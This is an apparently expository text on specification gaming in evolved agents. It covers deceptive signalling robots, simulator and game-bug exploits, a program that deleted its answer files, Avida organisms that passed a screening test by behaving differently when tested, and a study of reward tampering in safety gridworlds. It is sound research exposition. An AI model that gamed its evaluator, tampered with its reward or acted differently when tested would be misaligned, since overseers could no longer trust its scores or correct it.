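Two experiments can award points in the same way and still evolve opposite behaviours, because the designer also decides whose points count towards selection. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues tested this in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), using simulated colonies of ten robots. Each colony had an arena three metres square with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. Every 50 milliseconds, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison.

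Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using it carried no direct penalty, but only eight robots fitted around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away. A robot whose light attracted others to the food could therefore lose its own place.

Each colony consisted of either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. In some runs, the parents of the next generation were the 200 robots out of 1,000 with the best individual scores. In others, they were all the members of the best 20 colonies out of 100. Floreano and colleagues ran each of the four combinations 20 times, for 500 generations each time, and also ran controls in which the blue lights did not work.

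| Colony members | Parents | Colony score compared with no lights | What the robots did with the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | best colonies | higher | signalled at the food in 12 runs and at the poison in 8 |
| Clones | best individuals | higher | similar, but with much rarer signals at the poison |
| Unrelated | best colonies | higher | similar, but with much rarer signals at the poison |
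| Unrelated | best individuals | lower | lit up away from the food |

When colonies of clones were selected as a whole, both signalling conventions worked. In the 12 runs where the light came to mark food, robots approached it, and in seven of the eight where it marked poison, they avoided it. Marking food worked better, with an average score of 259.6 against 197.0, yet none of the poison-marking runs switched during the last 200 generations. A mutant that lights up at the food drives away robots that avoid blue light. *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics* explains that, in general, a signal and its response must evolve together, since either alone can be useless or harmful.

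Robots abandoned the poison signal more easily when they used it less consistently. Among robots that used the signal, clones selected by colony lit up 82.3% of the time when they detected poison, compared with 18.3% for clones selected individually and 24.0% for unrelated robots selected by colony. Robots switched to marking the food in three runs with individually selected clones and in one run with unrelated robots selected by colony.

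When the robots were unrelated and selected individually, being able to signal made colonies do worse than colonies without lights. Robots tended to light up far from the food, and in 17 of the 20 runs other robots still moved towards the light. Floreano and colleagues tested for this attraction by placing a robot 50 cm from a stationary, lit robot and checking whether it had moved closer after ten time steps.

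They call the signals deceptive because of their effect, without implying intention. In their tentative explanation, robots at first light up at random. Once robots learn to stay at the food, more of them gather there, so blue light is more common near the food and robots benefit from approaching it. After that, a robot that lights up elsewhere draws competitors away from the food. In a separate experiment that forced robots to light up at random, they evolved to approach blue light, which supports the first part of this explanation.

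Whether helping is advantageous depends on what selection copies. A robot that guides a clone to the food helps an identical genome, and a robot selected with its colony shares in the colony's success. An unrelated robot selected on its own score gets neither benefit. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* states the general rule that a swarm does better on the user's objective the more closely each individual's interest matches the group's welfare. The controls from the 2007 experiment suggest that this rule needs qualifying, because with the lights disabled, unrelated robots selected by colony did worst of the four groups. This is probably because copying a whole colony copies its bad foragers along with its good ones.

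Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, looked more closely at unrelated robots under individual selection. They measured how reliably the blue light indicated where the food was, on a scale from 0 to 1. At first the robots lit up at random, about half the time, and as they gathered at the food, this reliability rose to 0.12 in generation 16. It then fell sharply until generation 46, as selection removed robots that lit up while feeding. From generation 52 onwards, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

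But the robots never completely stopped revealing where the food was. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up near the food, while 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues argue that as the light carries less information, other robots respond to it less, so a robot loses less by lighting up beside its food. Selection against doing so therefore weakens before the behaviour has disappeared, and mutation keeps bringing it back.

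The researchers then cut the mutation rate a hundredfold for the second half of the run. Robots lit up near the food a third less often, but the light was just as informative as before, because better foraging had brought more robots to the food. The fitness function did not score the use of light. Examining a single robot from the final population could easily have misled someone about how the others behaved.

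### Repairing the score

Researchers usually respond to a bad result by adding a penalty to the fitness function. In *Evolving Sims's creatures for bipedal gait*, Azarbadegan, Broz and Nehaniv penalised falling and rewarded creatures for moving while carrying something. The creatures evolved two-legged bodies with a stepping gait. The researchers had also biased the bodies towards specialised limbs, so the penalty only partly explains the result.

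A penalty also needs a weight, and it is hard to know the right one in advance. *Emergent Morphology* describes simulated walkers that scored extra points for holding their heads high and lost points for moving them a lot or hitting the ground with them. All the populations got better at moving, but in some the creatures swung their heads wildly to shift their body weight or used them as feet. The weights on these extra terms varied between experiments, and the paper calls choosing them "not trivial". The right values depended on how many ways the body could move, how long each test lasted and how the simulated physics worked.

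Suppose swinging the head earns 3 extra points for distance and involves 2 units of head movement. With a penalty of 1 point per unit, swinging still gains a point and will spread, but with a penalty of 2 it loses a point and dies out. With a penalty of 20, a creature that hardly moves may beat every walker. Any change to the body or the length of the test can change both the points earned by swinging and the amount of head movement involved.

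How a designer combines objectives matters as much as how they are weighted. Floreano and Mondada multiplied their three terms, so a zero in any one made the whole score zero. If they had added them, the careful driver in the first table would have scored 2.3, the robot pressing against the wall 2.0, and the motionless and spinning robots 1.9 each. The careful driver would still win, but early generations contain few robots that drive that well. A clumsy driver with V at 0.3, Δv at 0.09 and i at 0.4 would score 1.6 under addition, below the other three robots, but 0.13 under multiplication, above all three.

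A designer can also keep the objectives separate and have the search discard a candidate only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on one. This avoids choosing weights, but it doesn't remove degenerate behaviour. Compared with the careful driver, the motionless robot scores higher on straightness and distance from the walls, the spinning robot on speed and distance, and the robot at the wall on speed and straightness. Each of the four scores higher than every other on at least one objective, so the search keeps them all and somebody still has to choose between them.

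Staged tasks are meant to solve the bootstrap problem. In ESP, a method for evolving virtual creatures, a person writes a "syllabus" of simple skills. The creatures learn these in order and keep each one while they learn the next. Robohub, a robotics news site, credits the method with breaking a barrier in how complex the behaviour of evolved creatures could be. But Nelson and colleagues point out that with staged tasks the designer has to plan the route to a solution as well as some of its features, and may not be able to do this for a difficult task.

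Floreano and Mondada tried staging with their battery robot, with little success. When they put small obstacles in the arena from the start, the robots did not learn to return regularly to the charger. So they added the obstacles only once the robots could find it. After almost 1,000 hours, the best robots could reach the charger from only a few starting positions. Floreano and Mondada thought that robots able to learn during their lives might do better, and acknowledged that the result raised a serious question about harsher environments.

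People can judge the candidates directly instead of writing a formula, and they have caught faults that a formula missed. Marc Schoenauer used evolutionary search to infer underground rock structures from the echoes of controlled explosions, and scored them by a standard criterion from geology. The results scored very well, but an expert rejected them because they showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that nobody with experience of seismic data would accept.

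Having a person judge every candidate is much harder. Floreano and Mondada's corridor experiment was a small search, yet it tested 8,000 controllers over about 65 hours. An observer can also judge only visible behaviour. Anyone watching Ellefsen's agents would have seen them eat the food and leave the poison, and would have had good reason to approve of them.

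## How evolved agents exploit simulators, hardware and scoring code

When Karl Sims's walking creatures fell over to gain speed, his simulator measured their speed correctly. But it miscalculated the motion of some of his swimming creatures, which let them move at physically impossible speeds. Sims had scored them by swimming speed, which was what he wanted, so the fault was in the evaluator. Such faults can occur in any part of an evaluator, from the simulated physics to the code that compares a program's output with the right answer.

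### Simulated physics

A physics simulator calculates movement in short time steps. According to Lehman and colleagues, Sims at first used the Euler method, which treats the speeds and forces at the start of a step as constant until the step ends. This is accurate enough for ordinary movement, but when a limb twitches quickly, the forces on it change a good deal within a single step, and the errors accumulate.

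Simulating a weight bobbing on a spring with the Euler method shows how numerical error can create energy. Each step multiplies the weight's energy by 1 + (ωΔt)², where Δt is the length of the step and ω is the rate of oscillation. If ωΔt is 0.01, the weight gains only 1% over 100 steps. If it bobs thirty times as fast, the same 100 steps multiply its energy more than 5,000 times. In water, drag would absorb much of this gain, but a creature could still gain energy from this error by twitching small body parts, and Sims's search found creatures that did. His published simulator used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and shortens the step when the error is too large.

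The jumping creatures exploited a bug in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the program threw it into the air. After Sims patched these faults, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. His web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, points to a video of "bloopers" that shows unexpected ways of cheating.

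Nearly twenty years later, in *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved soft robots in a simulator with a subtler fault. The robots were made of up to 1,000 small cubes, some of which swelled and shrank like muscles. The team scored each robot by how far its centre of mass moved during ten muscle cycles. To save computing time, the simulator set the length of its time step by the number of cubes, on the assumption that larger robots would be less stable and need shorter steps. Lehman and colleagues recount that some robots evolved to have only a few cubes, which gave them long steps. Their lowest cubes could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cubes out with a force that no muscle had supplied, and the robots vibrated quickly across the floor.

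A cube falling at 1 metre per second sinks 0.1 mm into the ground in a time step of a ten-thousandth of a second, but 1 mm in a step ten times as long. If the simulator pushes back like a spring, the stored energy grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step supplies a hundred times as much energy. A robot could make its own test less accurate by changing its body. Cheney and colleagues increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step. In one version of the experiment, they also reduced a robot's score in proportion to its number of cubes, so a robot with 400 out of 1,000 cubes kept 60% of its score. In the unpatched simulator, this penalty would have pushed robots further towards the exploit by favouring smaller bodies.

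Better software reduces such faults but doesn't eliminate them. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 with a commercial physics engine. They limited the forces on the joints, but creatures still evolved movements too violent for the engine to calculate, and the errors grew until the body parts flew off in random directions. They stopped any simulation in which the engine issued too many warnings or the parts moved too fast. A shorter time step would have made the simulation more stable, but a run already took four to eight hours, and halving the step would have roughly doubled that. They later tried newer engines, which were more stable but still failed in some situations, and concluded that any evolutionary system of this kind would probably need checks like the ones they had used.

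### Overflow, crashes and game bugs

Robert Feldt's aircraft-brake experiment failed because of the way computers store numbers. In his simulation, an aircraft landing on a carrier hooked onto a cable wound around two drums, and the evolved program controlled the pressure on the drums. A good program stopped the plane without overstressing the aircraft, cable or pilot. Feldt expected good programs to take many generations to evolve, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers.

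Feldt found no bugs in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. The fault was in the calculation of the force when the hook caught the cable. A computer that stores a whole number in 16 bits can count from 0 to 65,535, and adding one more takes it back to 0. Something similar happened to the force in Feldt's simulator, where a value too large to store could roll over to zero. A program that applied enormous pressure could therefore appear to put no stress on the plane and get a perfect score. Feldt discovered the fault because he had a sense of how hard the problem should be, and watching the score rise would not have revealed it.

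When candidates compete against other programs, those programs are part of the evaluator. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinitely large board. One student entered an evolved neural network whose move encoding could represent extremely distant squares. The network won many games by opening on one of these squares. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the game. A human player would have no reason to try that move, since it is useless under the rules.

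Evolved agents have also exploited bugs in commercial game software. In the video game NERO, players train simulated robots that evolve while the game is running. Players can put up walls to teach the robots to avoid obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them walk straight up the walls. The developers traced this to a little-known bug in the game engine and patched it, and the robots went back to walking around the walls.

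The best-known bug of this kind is in Q\*bert, an Atari game about hopping between platforms. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks with 1.7 million weights to play eight Atari games. At each step, their evolution strategy scored 798 noisy copies of the current network on one playthrough each and used only the 50 best to form the next network. One of the Q\*bert networks finished the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to almost a million before the time limit, but the game did not move on to the second level. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at around 24,000 and report that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about the bug.

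Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't say how many training runs found the bug, but their scores suggest that only one of the three runs they report in detail did. They tested the final network from each of these runs in 30 games, and the average scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. Only the first average is high enough to include games worth nearly a million points. The games differed only in how long the network had to wait before its first move, but even the best network scored low in 22 of its 30, so the record comes from a minority of one network's games.

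The exploit survived selection even though it was unreliable. If the noisy copies also triggered the bug in 8 games out of 30, more than 200 of the 798 would score close to a million, filling all 50 top places. The exploit was sensitive to how the game started, whereas averaging over noisy copies guards against sensitivity to the weights. Chrabaszcz and colleagues observe that even some of their best networks did not cope well with such changes in the game.

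A second Q\*bert network repeatedly lured an enemy to the edge of the platforms and jumped off, so that the enemy followed it and died. Lehman and colleagues describe this as a known bug, in which the game fails to count the jump as a lost life. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the network does lose a life, but killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra one. If they are right, the software worked as designed, although the network still did not go on to finish the level.

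### Test suites for programs

Evaluators that contain no physics can also have loopholes. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code, and its fitness function is the number of tests that the changed software passes. It has repaired real faults, including one that froze Microsoft's Zune music players on the last day of a leap year. But programmers write tests to catch other programmers' mistakes, and evolved programs can be wrong in ways that no programmer would be. Lehman and colleagues give three examples, and the last column of the table lists a suggested repair for each.

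| What the evaluator checked | What the evolved program did | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| whether the numbers in a sorted list were in order | always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order | also check that the list contains all the original numbers |
| how far the output differed from the right answers, stored in text files | deleted the text files, after which every program got a perfect score | keep the answers where the program cannot reach them |
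| how much processor time the program used | went to sleep forever, which used no processor time | limit the total elapsed time as well |

Deleting the answer files did more harm than an ordinary loophole. When a program returns an empty list, only that program and its descendants benefit, and selection spreads the trick over several generations. Deleting the answers immediately gave every other program in the population a perfect score, whatever its code did, so selection could no longer favour good programs over bad ones. The researchers noticed because many programs got perfect scores all at once, and when they read the code, it was still obviously broken.

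The researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions. The file deletion and the sleeping programs both depended on what a candidate was allowed to do to the computer, and the same concern applies when language models write the candidate programs.

### A test that organisms evolved to pass

Researchers sometimes add a test to keep unwanted candidates out of the population. Charles Ofria did this in Avida, the platform on which the step-counting organism evolved. He wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations. But organisms could also evolve to perform the tasks that Avida rewards with extra speed, which obscured this effect. So whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the experiment and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent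 did, he deleted it.

Copying speeds stayed level for a while, as Ofria intended, but then rose. He discovered that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. The surviving mutants stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test, and then copied themselves quickly in the main population. They didn't need to be aware of the test, because the screening deleted any mutant that was fast everywhere and left only the fast mutants that behaved differently in the test.

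Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one, so organisms could no longer tell the two apart. This helped, but copying speeds still rose. Some organisms evolved to perform the tasks that increased their speed only some of the time, depending on the random inputs. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and its offspring could then copy faster in the main population whenever they performed the task.

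A test that deletes half of such mutants does little to stop them, because it runs only when a mutation occurs. A mutant that passes can make any number of exact copies without being tested again.

Ofria's third repair worked. He tracked copying speed along each line of descent in the main population and deleted any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This removed the need for a separate test, so organisms could no longer escape deletion by copying slowly in the test and faster afterwards.

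### The reality gap

Ofria's organisms behaved differently in the test and in the main population. Similarly, robot controllers evolved in simulation often perform worse on a physical machine, a difference researchers call the reality gap. The gap can arise because the controllers exploit errors in the simulator, as the twitching swimmers did, but these errors are usually too small to notice on a screen.

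Suppose a controller's simulated score is S = R + E, where R is the score it would get in reality and E is the simulator's error. Selection acts only on S, so it favours candidates with a large E as well as those with a large R. If R and E are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 10 and 5, then E accounts for a fifth of the variance in S. The best of 1,000 random candidates will score about 36 points above average in simulation, and on average about 7 of those points will be error. A serious bug makes E enormous for a few candidates, and nearly all of the winner's score may then come from the bug. A more accurate simulator reduces the error, but a larger search is more likely to find candidates that benefit from whatever error remains.

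One remedy is to avoid simulation, as Floreano and Mondada did with their corridor robot. But real tests are slow, and Lehman points out that they can also damage the robot and its surroundings. Evolution can also exploit quirks of real hardware, as it did with a circuit that worked properly only on the chip where it evolved.

A second remedy is to add noise to the simulation. In 1995, Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey used simulation to evolve controllers that made a small wheeled robot avoid obstacles and seek light. They varied the random noise in the simulated sensors and motors. When they loaded the controllers onto the real robot, it behaved most like the simulated one if the simulated noise had been about as strong as the real noise. A controller that evolves without noise can rely on exact sensor readings, which a real sensor never repeats. But with too much noise, a controller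 may come to depend on the noise itself, for example to shake the robot out of a corner.

Jakobi later developed this into what he called minimal simulations. The designer first decides which features of the world the behaviour should depend on. For the robot that drives to a lamp, one such feature is that the sensor on the lamp's side receives more light. The simulator models these features and varies them a little between trials, so that the controller can tolerate small errors in them. It varies everything else so much that a controller can't rely on it. For the lamp robot, this might include reflections from the floor and the exact response of each sensor. Jakobi used this method to evolve a controller for a robot that had to notice which side of a corridor a light was on and turn that way at the next junction. The controller worked on the real robot.

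Minimal simulations can be crude and fast, since they need to model only a few features accurately. But the designer must know in advance which features matter. If she randomises a feature that the best solution relies on, the search can't find that solution, and if she leaves in a regularity that doesn't exist in the real world, a controller can exploit it.

Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux proposed in 2013 that the search should treat transfer to reality as a separate goal. They suspected that the best controllers in simulation often score well because they exploit what the simulator models badly. Their method occasionally runs an evolved controller on the real robot and measures how far its behaviour differs from the simulation. It uses these few measurements to build a rough statistical model that estimates the difference for controllers that have never run on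 the robot. The search then looks for controllers with a high simulated score and a small estimated difference.

Koos and colleagues tested this on a wheeled robot that had to navigate and a four-legged robot that had to walk. For each, about ten trials on the physical robot were enough to find controllers that worked well in reality. The method doesn't require the designer to know what the simulator gets wrong. But the statistical model is also part of the evaluator, and its estimates are least reliable for controllers that behave unlike any tested so far. Selection can favour a controller because the model underestimates its error, and only another trial on the robot will reveal this.

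Recent work on humanoid robots uses real measurements to correct the simulator, though it trains controllers with reinforcement learning instead of evolution. In 2025, Tairan He and colleagues presented ASAP, which trains a controller in simulation to copy human movements and then records what happens when the real robot tries them. It uses the recordings to learn a correction that makes the simulated robot respond more like the real one, and continues training in the corrected simulator. With ASAP, the robot followed the intended movements more closely than with several other methods, including randomising the simulator's physics. The paper also criticises randomisation for often making robots overly cautious, a drawback of preparing a controller for conditions it will never meet.

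A successful transfer does not always show that a controller can cope with the ordinary world. Lehman observes that researchers often build the real environment to resemble the bare simulated one, and that many demonstrations are closely supervised one-off trials. Before Cheney's experiments, other researchers had built an evolved soft robot that could move, but it relied on a pressure chamber to make its material expand and contract.

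### Useful debugging or endless patching

Lehman and colleagues argue that exploits can help researchers by revealing faults that would otherwise stay in the simulator. Evolutionary search found the Q\*bert bug, which had gone unnoticed for decades. The overflow Feldt encountered led him to propose using evolution to test software, and others later recognised this work as an early contribution to search-based software engineering.

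An ordinary evolutionary run is a limited way to find bugs, though, because it favours only those that raise the score, and once one exploit has taken over the population, the search is unlikely to find another. The next bug may appear only after someone has understood and fixed the first and restarted the search. A run that ends without an exploit therefore doesn't show that the simulator is free of bugs.

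Evolution can also help hide a bug by compensating for it. David Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in the air. A change they made to the simulator accidentally disabled the arm's main motor. Evolution then took five times as long but still succeeded. The arm turned its elbow slowly away from the target and whipped it back, which swung the whole robot round a little at a time. They discovered the fault by watching the arm, and might have missed it if they had looked only at the final scores.

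How much patching an experiment needs depends partly on the kind of repair. Raising the minimum size of Cheney's soft robots ruled out the bodies that had exploited the time step, but larger bodies might still have exploited another setting. Changing how the simulator chose the time step fixed the cause. Ofria's first two repairs also left the cause in place, which was a separate test for organisms to pass, and his third removed it. Taylor and Massey's automatic checks catch many different failures without anyone needing to understand each one, but they may also reject vigorous creatures that exploit no flaw.

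Whether the effort is worthwhile also depends on what the simulator is for. The developers of NERO had to fix their game anyway, so the wall-climbing robots saved them some testing. Bugs were less useful to William Punch and a group of physicists, who were searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search scored arrangements with the physicists' own well-tested energy model, and it placed all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model and ran the search again, but it found another very low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

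## Searching for varied behaviour instead of one best score

The physicists who worked with William Punch found two faults in their energy model one at a time, because each run settled on a single kind of answer. An ordinary evolutionary search shows its user little besides the highest-scoring behaviour. Once that behaviour takes over the population, all others disappear, including valid solutions and loopholes that score slightly lower.

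Keeping the genomes varied doesn't guarantee varied behaviour, because many genomes can produce the same behaviour. Most possible genomes for Watson and colleagues' light-seeking robots make them loop, so a population could contain a thousand different genomes that all produce looping. To survey what an agent can do, the search has to compare behaviours directly. It does this with a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises what an agent did during its run. For a light-seeking robot, these could be the two coordinates of where it stopped.

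### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced novelty search in 2008. It ignores the task score and favours candidates that behave differently from those before them. In each generation, the search does the following:

1. Run every candidate and record its behaviour descriptor.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries.
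3. Give the candidate a novelty score, which is its average distance from those k neighbours: ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]. Here x is the candidate's behaviour and μ₁ to μₖ are its neighbours.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its novelty score is above a threshold.
5. Choose the candidates with the highest novelty scores as parents.

For example, let the descriptor be how far along a corridor a robot stops, and let k be 2. Earlier robots stopped at 30, 32, 35 and 80 cm. A new robot that stops at 33 cm is 1 cm and 2 cm from its nearest neighbours, so it scores 1.5. One that stops at 60 cm is 20 cm and 25 cm from its two nearest, so it scores 22.5. Once several robots have stopped near 60 cm, doing so again scores almost nothing. Without the archive, the population could abandon part of the corridor and later score highly for returning to it.

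Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. The ordinary fitness function rewarded a robot for finishing close to the goal. This reward was deceptive because some dead ends ended near the goal, while the correct route first led away from it. Novelty search used the robot's final position as the descriptor. Both searches used NEAT, which starts from a small neural network and evolves its connections as well as its weights. A third version chose parents at random. Each version had 40 runs on each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

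| Maze | Ordinary fitness | Novelty search | Random parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | solved in 40 runs, after 56,334 evaluations on average | solved in 40 runs, after 18,274 on average | solved in 21 runs |
| Hard | solved in 3 runs | solved in 39 runs, after 35,109 on average | solved in 4 runs |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting closer to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. In a typical run with this reward, the robots' final positions clustered in the dead ends. In a run that rewarded novelty instead, they were spread across the whole maze, which gave a better picture of where these robots could go.

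The maze's outer walls helped novelty search by limiting the number of new places a robot could reach. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the walls, robots could score well for novelty by wandering off in slightly different directions. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and ordinary fitness-based search solved it in 2.

They also evolved a simulated two-legged robot, using a descriptor that recorded the position of its centre of mass every second for 15 seconds. A search for distance alone tends to settle on falling forwards, much as Sims's creatures did. Novelty search also rewards the first few ways of falling, but after those, a robot has to stay upright for longer to do anything new. Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance. The best robot from novelty search travelled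 13.7 metres, and the best one selected for distance travelled 6.8 metres.

### MAP-Elites

Novelty search can fill its archive with incompetent behaviour, because a clumsy walk scores as well as a good one if both are new. Quality-diversity search keeps the best candidate found for each of many kinds of behaviour. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) gives a full account of the most widely known version, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a performance score and a descriptor, and divides the range of each number in the descriptor into intervals. This makes a grid in which each cell represents one kind of behaviour and holds at most one candidate.

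The search begins by running some random genomes and putting each in the cell that matches its behaviour. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the genome there, runs the copy, and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. The copy goes into that cell if the cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the current occupant, which it replaces.

For the lamp robot, the descriptor could be the share of the run spent in reverse and the total degrees turned. Splitting the first at 50% and the second at 360° gives four cells. The score is still 100 minus the final distance from the lamp. The numbers are again invented.

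| Candidate | Parent | Time in reverse | Total turning | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (random) | 0% | 40° | 55 | fills the forwards, direct cell |
| 2 | none (random) | 90% | 700° | 20 | fills the backwards, looping cell |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 60° | 70 | replaces 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 5% | 500° | 35 | fills the forwards, looping cell |
| 5 | 2 | 80% | 100° | 15 | fills the backwards, direct cell |
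| 6 | 4 | 0% | 80° | 65 | discarded, because 3 scores higher |
| 7 | 5 | 95% | 50° | 75 | replaces 5 |

The grid now looks like this:

| | Direct | Looping |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards | candidate 3, score 70 | candidate 4, score 35 |
| Backwards | candidate 7, score 75 | candidate 2, score 20 |

The user gets four different behaviours and can see how well each one performs. The best of them, candidate 7, descends from two of the worst. A search that kept only the two highest scorers would have dropped candidate 2 as soon as candidate 3 appeared, and candidates 5 and 7 would never have existed. Mouret and Clune report that, for this reason, MAP-Elites often finds a better top scorer than ordinary search, though they called their paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo its experiments.

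An empty cell is harder to interpret. The behaviour may be physically impossible for the robot, or the search may have failed to find a genome that produces it. Mouret and Clune point out that the algorithm provides no way to tell which is the case.

### Walking without feet, gripping without a working gripper

When a search fills a cell that people expected to stay empty, it can reveal an unintended behaviour. This happened in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014). The researchers wanted a six-legged robot to have many ways of walking ready in case it was damaged. The score was walking speed, and the descriptor was the share of time each of the six feet spent on the ground. Each share could be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which gives 15,625 (5⁶) cells. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on one computer, the grid held around 13,000 gaits.

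One cell required each of the robot's six feet to touch the ground 0% of the time. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team thought no gait could fill it. When one did, they watched the video and saw that the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The evaluator ignored the first few tenths of a second, so the feet could touch the ground during that time.

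A search for speed alone would have discarded this gait unless it was the fastest. This search compared it only with other gaits that kept every foot off the ground. The gait is a loophole if the designer meant the cell to show whether the robot could move without its legs, but it could be useful on a robot with broken feet.

The other gaits proved useful on the real robot. Cully and colleagues damaged it in four ways, including by removing two legs, and a standard hand-designed gait slowed from 0.24 to about 0.04 metres per second. The robot then tried promising gaits from its grid and used each result to revise its estimates for similar ones. It typically found a gait that worked after eight trials, in about a minute. The median speeds of the gaits it found ranged from 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second across the four kinds of damage.

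Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ecarlat and colleagues, who used MAP-Elites to make a robot arm move a small box to as many places as possible. The arm learned to push the box, pick it up and throw it into a basket. The researchers then disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close. They expected the arm only to push the box clumsily.

The researchers had disabled the gripper's motor and assumed that the arm could no longer grip, but the search found a way to open the gripper with the box. The arm first pushed the box towards its own base, then swept the gripper quickly across the table so that the box forced the fingers apart and lodged between them. The arm could then carry the box to a wide range of positions. The score did not include gripping, but a controller that could hold the box could fill cells that pushing could not reach. Lehman and colleagues don't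 say how many runs found the trick, so the result shows that the arm could still grip but not how easy the trick was to find.

### Whether variety preserves agents that do the task as intended

Searching for variety might also preserve good behaviour when the score is flawed. A controlled experiment from the University of Oslo, published in *Genetic Programming and Evolvable Machines* in 2023, tested this for reward tampering, in which an agent changes its reward or the information the reward is based on. The evolved program that deleted the files containing the correct answers did something similar.

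The researchers used two gridworlds, small worlds made of squares, from a set that DeepMind designed for safety research. An agent had 100 moves, and a neural network chose whether each was up, down, left or right.

In the first world, the agent could push a diamond and three rocks. Each move, it earned a point if the diamond was in the goal area and lost a point for each rock there. Stepping on one special square reversed the sign of the reward for rocks, and another square did the same for the diamond. An agent that reversed the reward for rocks and pushed everything into the goal area could earn four points per move, compared with one for the intended behaviour.

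In the second world, the agent had to water tomato plants by walking over them. Each watered plant had a 3% chance of drying out at every move, and the agent earned points for the plants that appeared watered. One square made every plant appear watered, even dry ones, so the agent could earn the maximum by going there and staying.

The researchers also calculated a safety score, which the search could not access. It counted only the reward that an agent had earned as intended, so an agent with a reward of 100 and a safety score of 20 had earned 80 points by tampering.

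The study compared four algorithms, which all used the same mutation and recombination. NEAT selected for reward and also protected varied genomes. Novelty search ignored the reward. The other two were quality-diversity methods: MAP-Elites and an older one, novelty search with local competition (NSLC), which favours candidates that are novel and outscore those most similar to them.

The three algorithms that used descriptors were each run with a task-specific kind and a generic kind. The task-specific descriptor was the final position of the diamond and the rocks in the first world, and the number of plants watered and the number of different squares visited in the second. The generic descriptor required no knowledge of the task. For the other two algorithms it was the complete list of 100 moves, but MAP-Elites would have needed a grid of 4¹⁰⁰ cells for that list. It instead used the number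 of times the agent moved in each direction, which has about 177,000 possible combinations. Each algorithm was run ten times in each setting, with a million evaluations per run.

| Algorithm | Descriptor | Rocks and diamond | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT | none | no safe agent preserved | no safe agent preserved; best safety score about 5 |
| Novelty search | task-specific | intended solution in all ten runs | some agents attempted the task, none close to human performance |
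| NSLC and MAP-Elites | task-specific | intended solution in all ten runs | some agents close to human performance, which is about 16, but not the best solution reliably |
| Novelty search | generic | no useful agent | no useful agent |
| NSLC | generic | intended solution in many runs | every agent tampered |
| MAP-Elites | generic | intended solution in many runs | no agent with a high safety score |

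NEAT protects varied genomes, but this did not help because its best networks behaved alike despite having different structures. With task-specific descriptors, the quality-diversity methods kept some agents that did the task properly, although in the tomato world tampering agents also became more common throughout the runs.

Tampering is harder in the world with rocks, where an agent has to find the right square and then push several objects, which is more complicated than pushing one diamond. In the tomato world, the agent only has to walk to a square and stay there. The researchers suggest that this easy reward removed the pressure to evolve more skilful behaviour, so the search missed the intermediate steps towards good watering.

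The complete list of moves made this worse. If the tampering square is three squares to the right and three down, there are 20 shortest routes to it. An agent that goes right three times and then down three times differs at all six moves from one that goes down three times and then right three times. NSLC therefore treats them as very different agents, though both are about to tamper in the same way, and it can fill its whole population with routes to one square.

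Even a population with safe agents in it needs someone to find them. The researchers demonstrated a simple procedure on the final populations of the two quality-diversity methods with task-specific descriptors:

1. Rank the agents by reward.
2. Test the highest-ranked agent that remains.
3. Discard it if it tampers, and go back to step 2.
4. Stop at the first agent whose safety score equals its reward in three tests.

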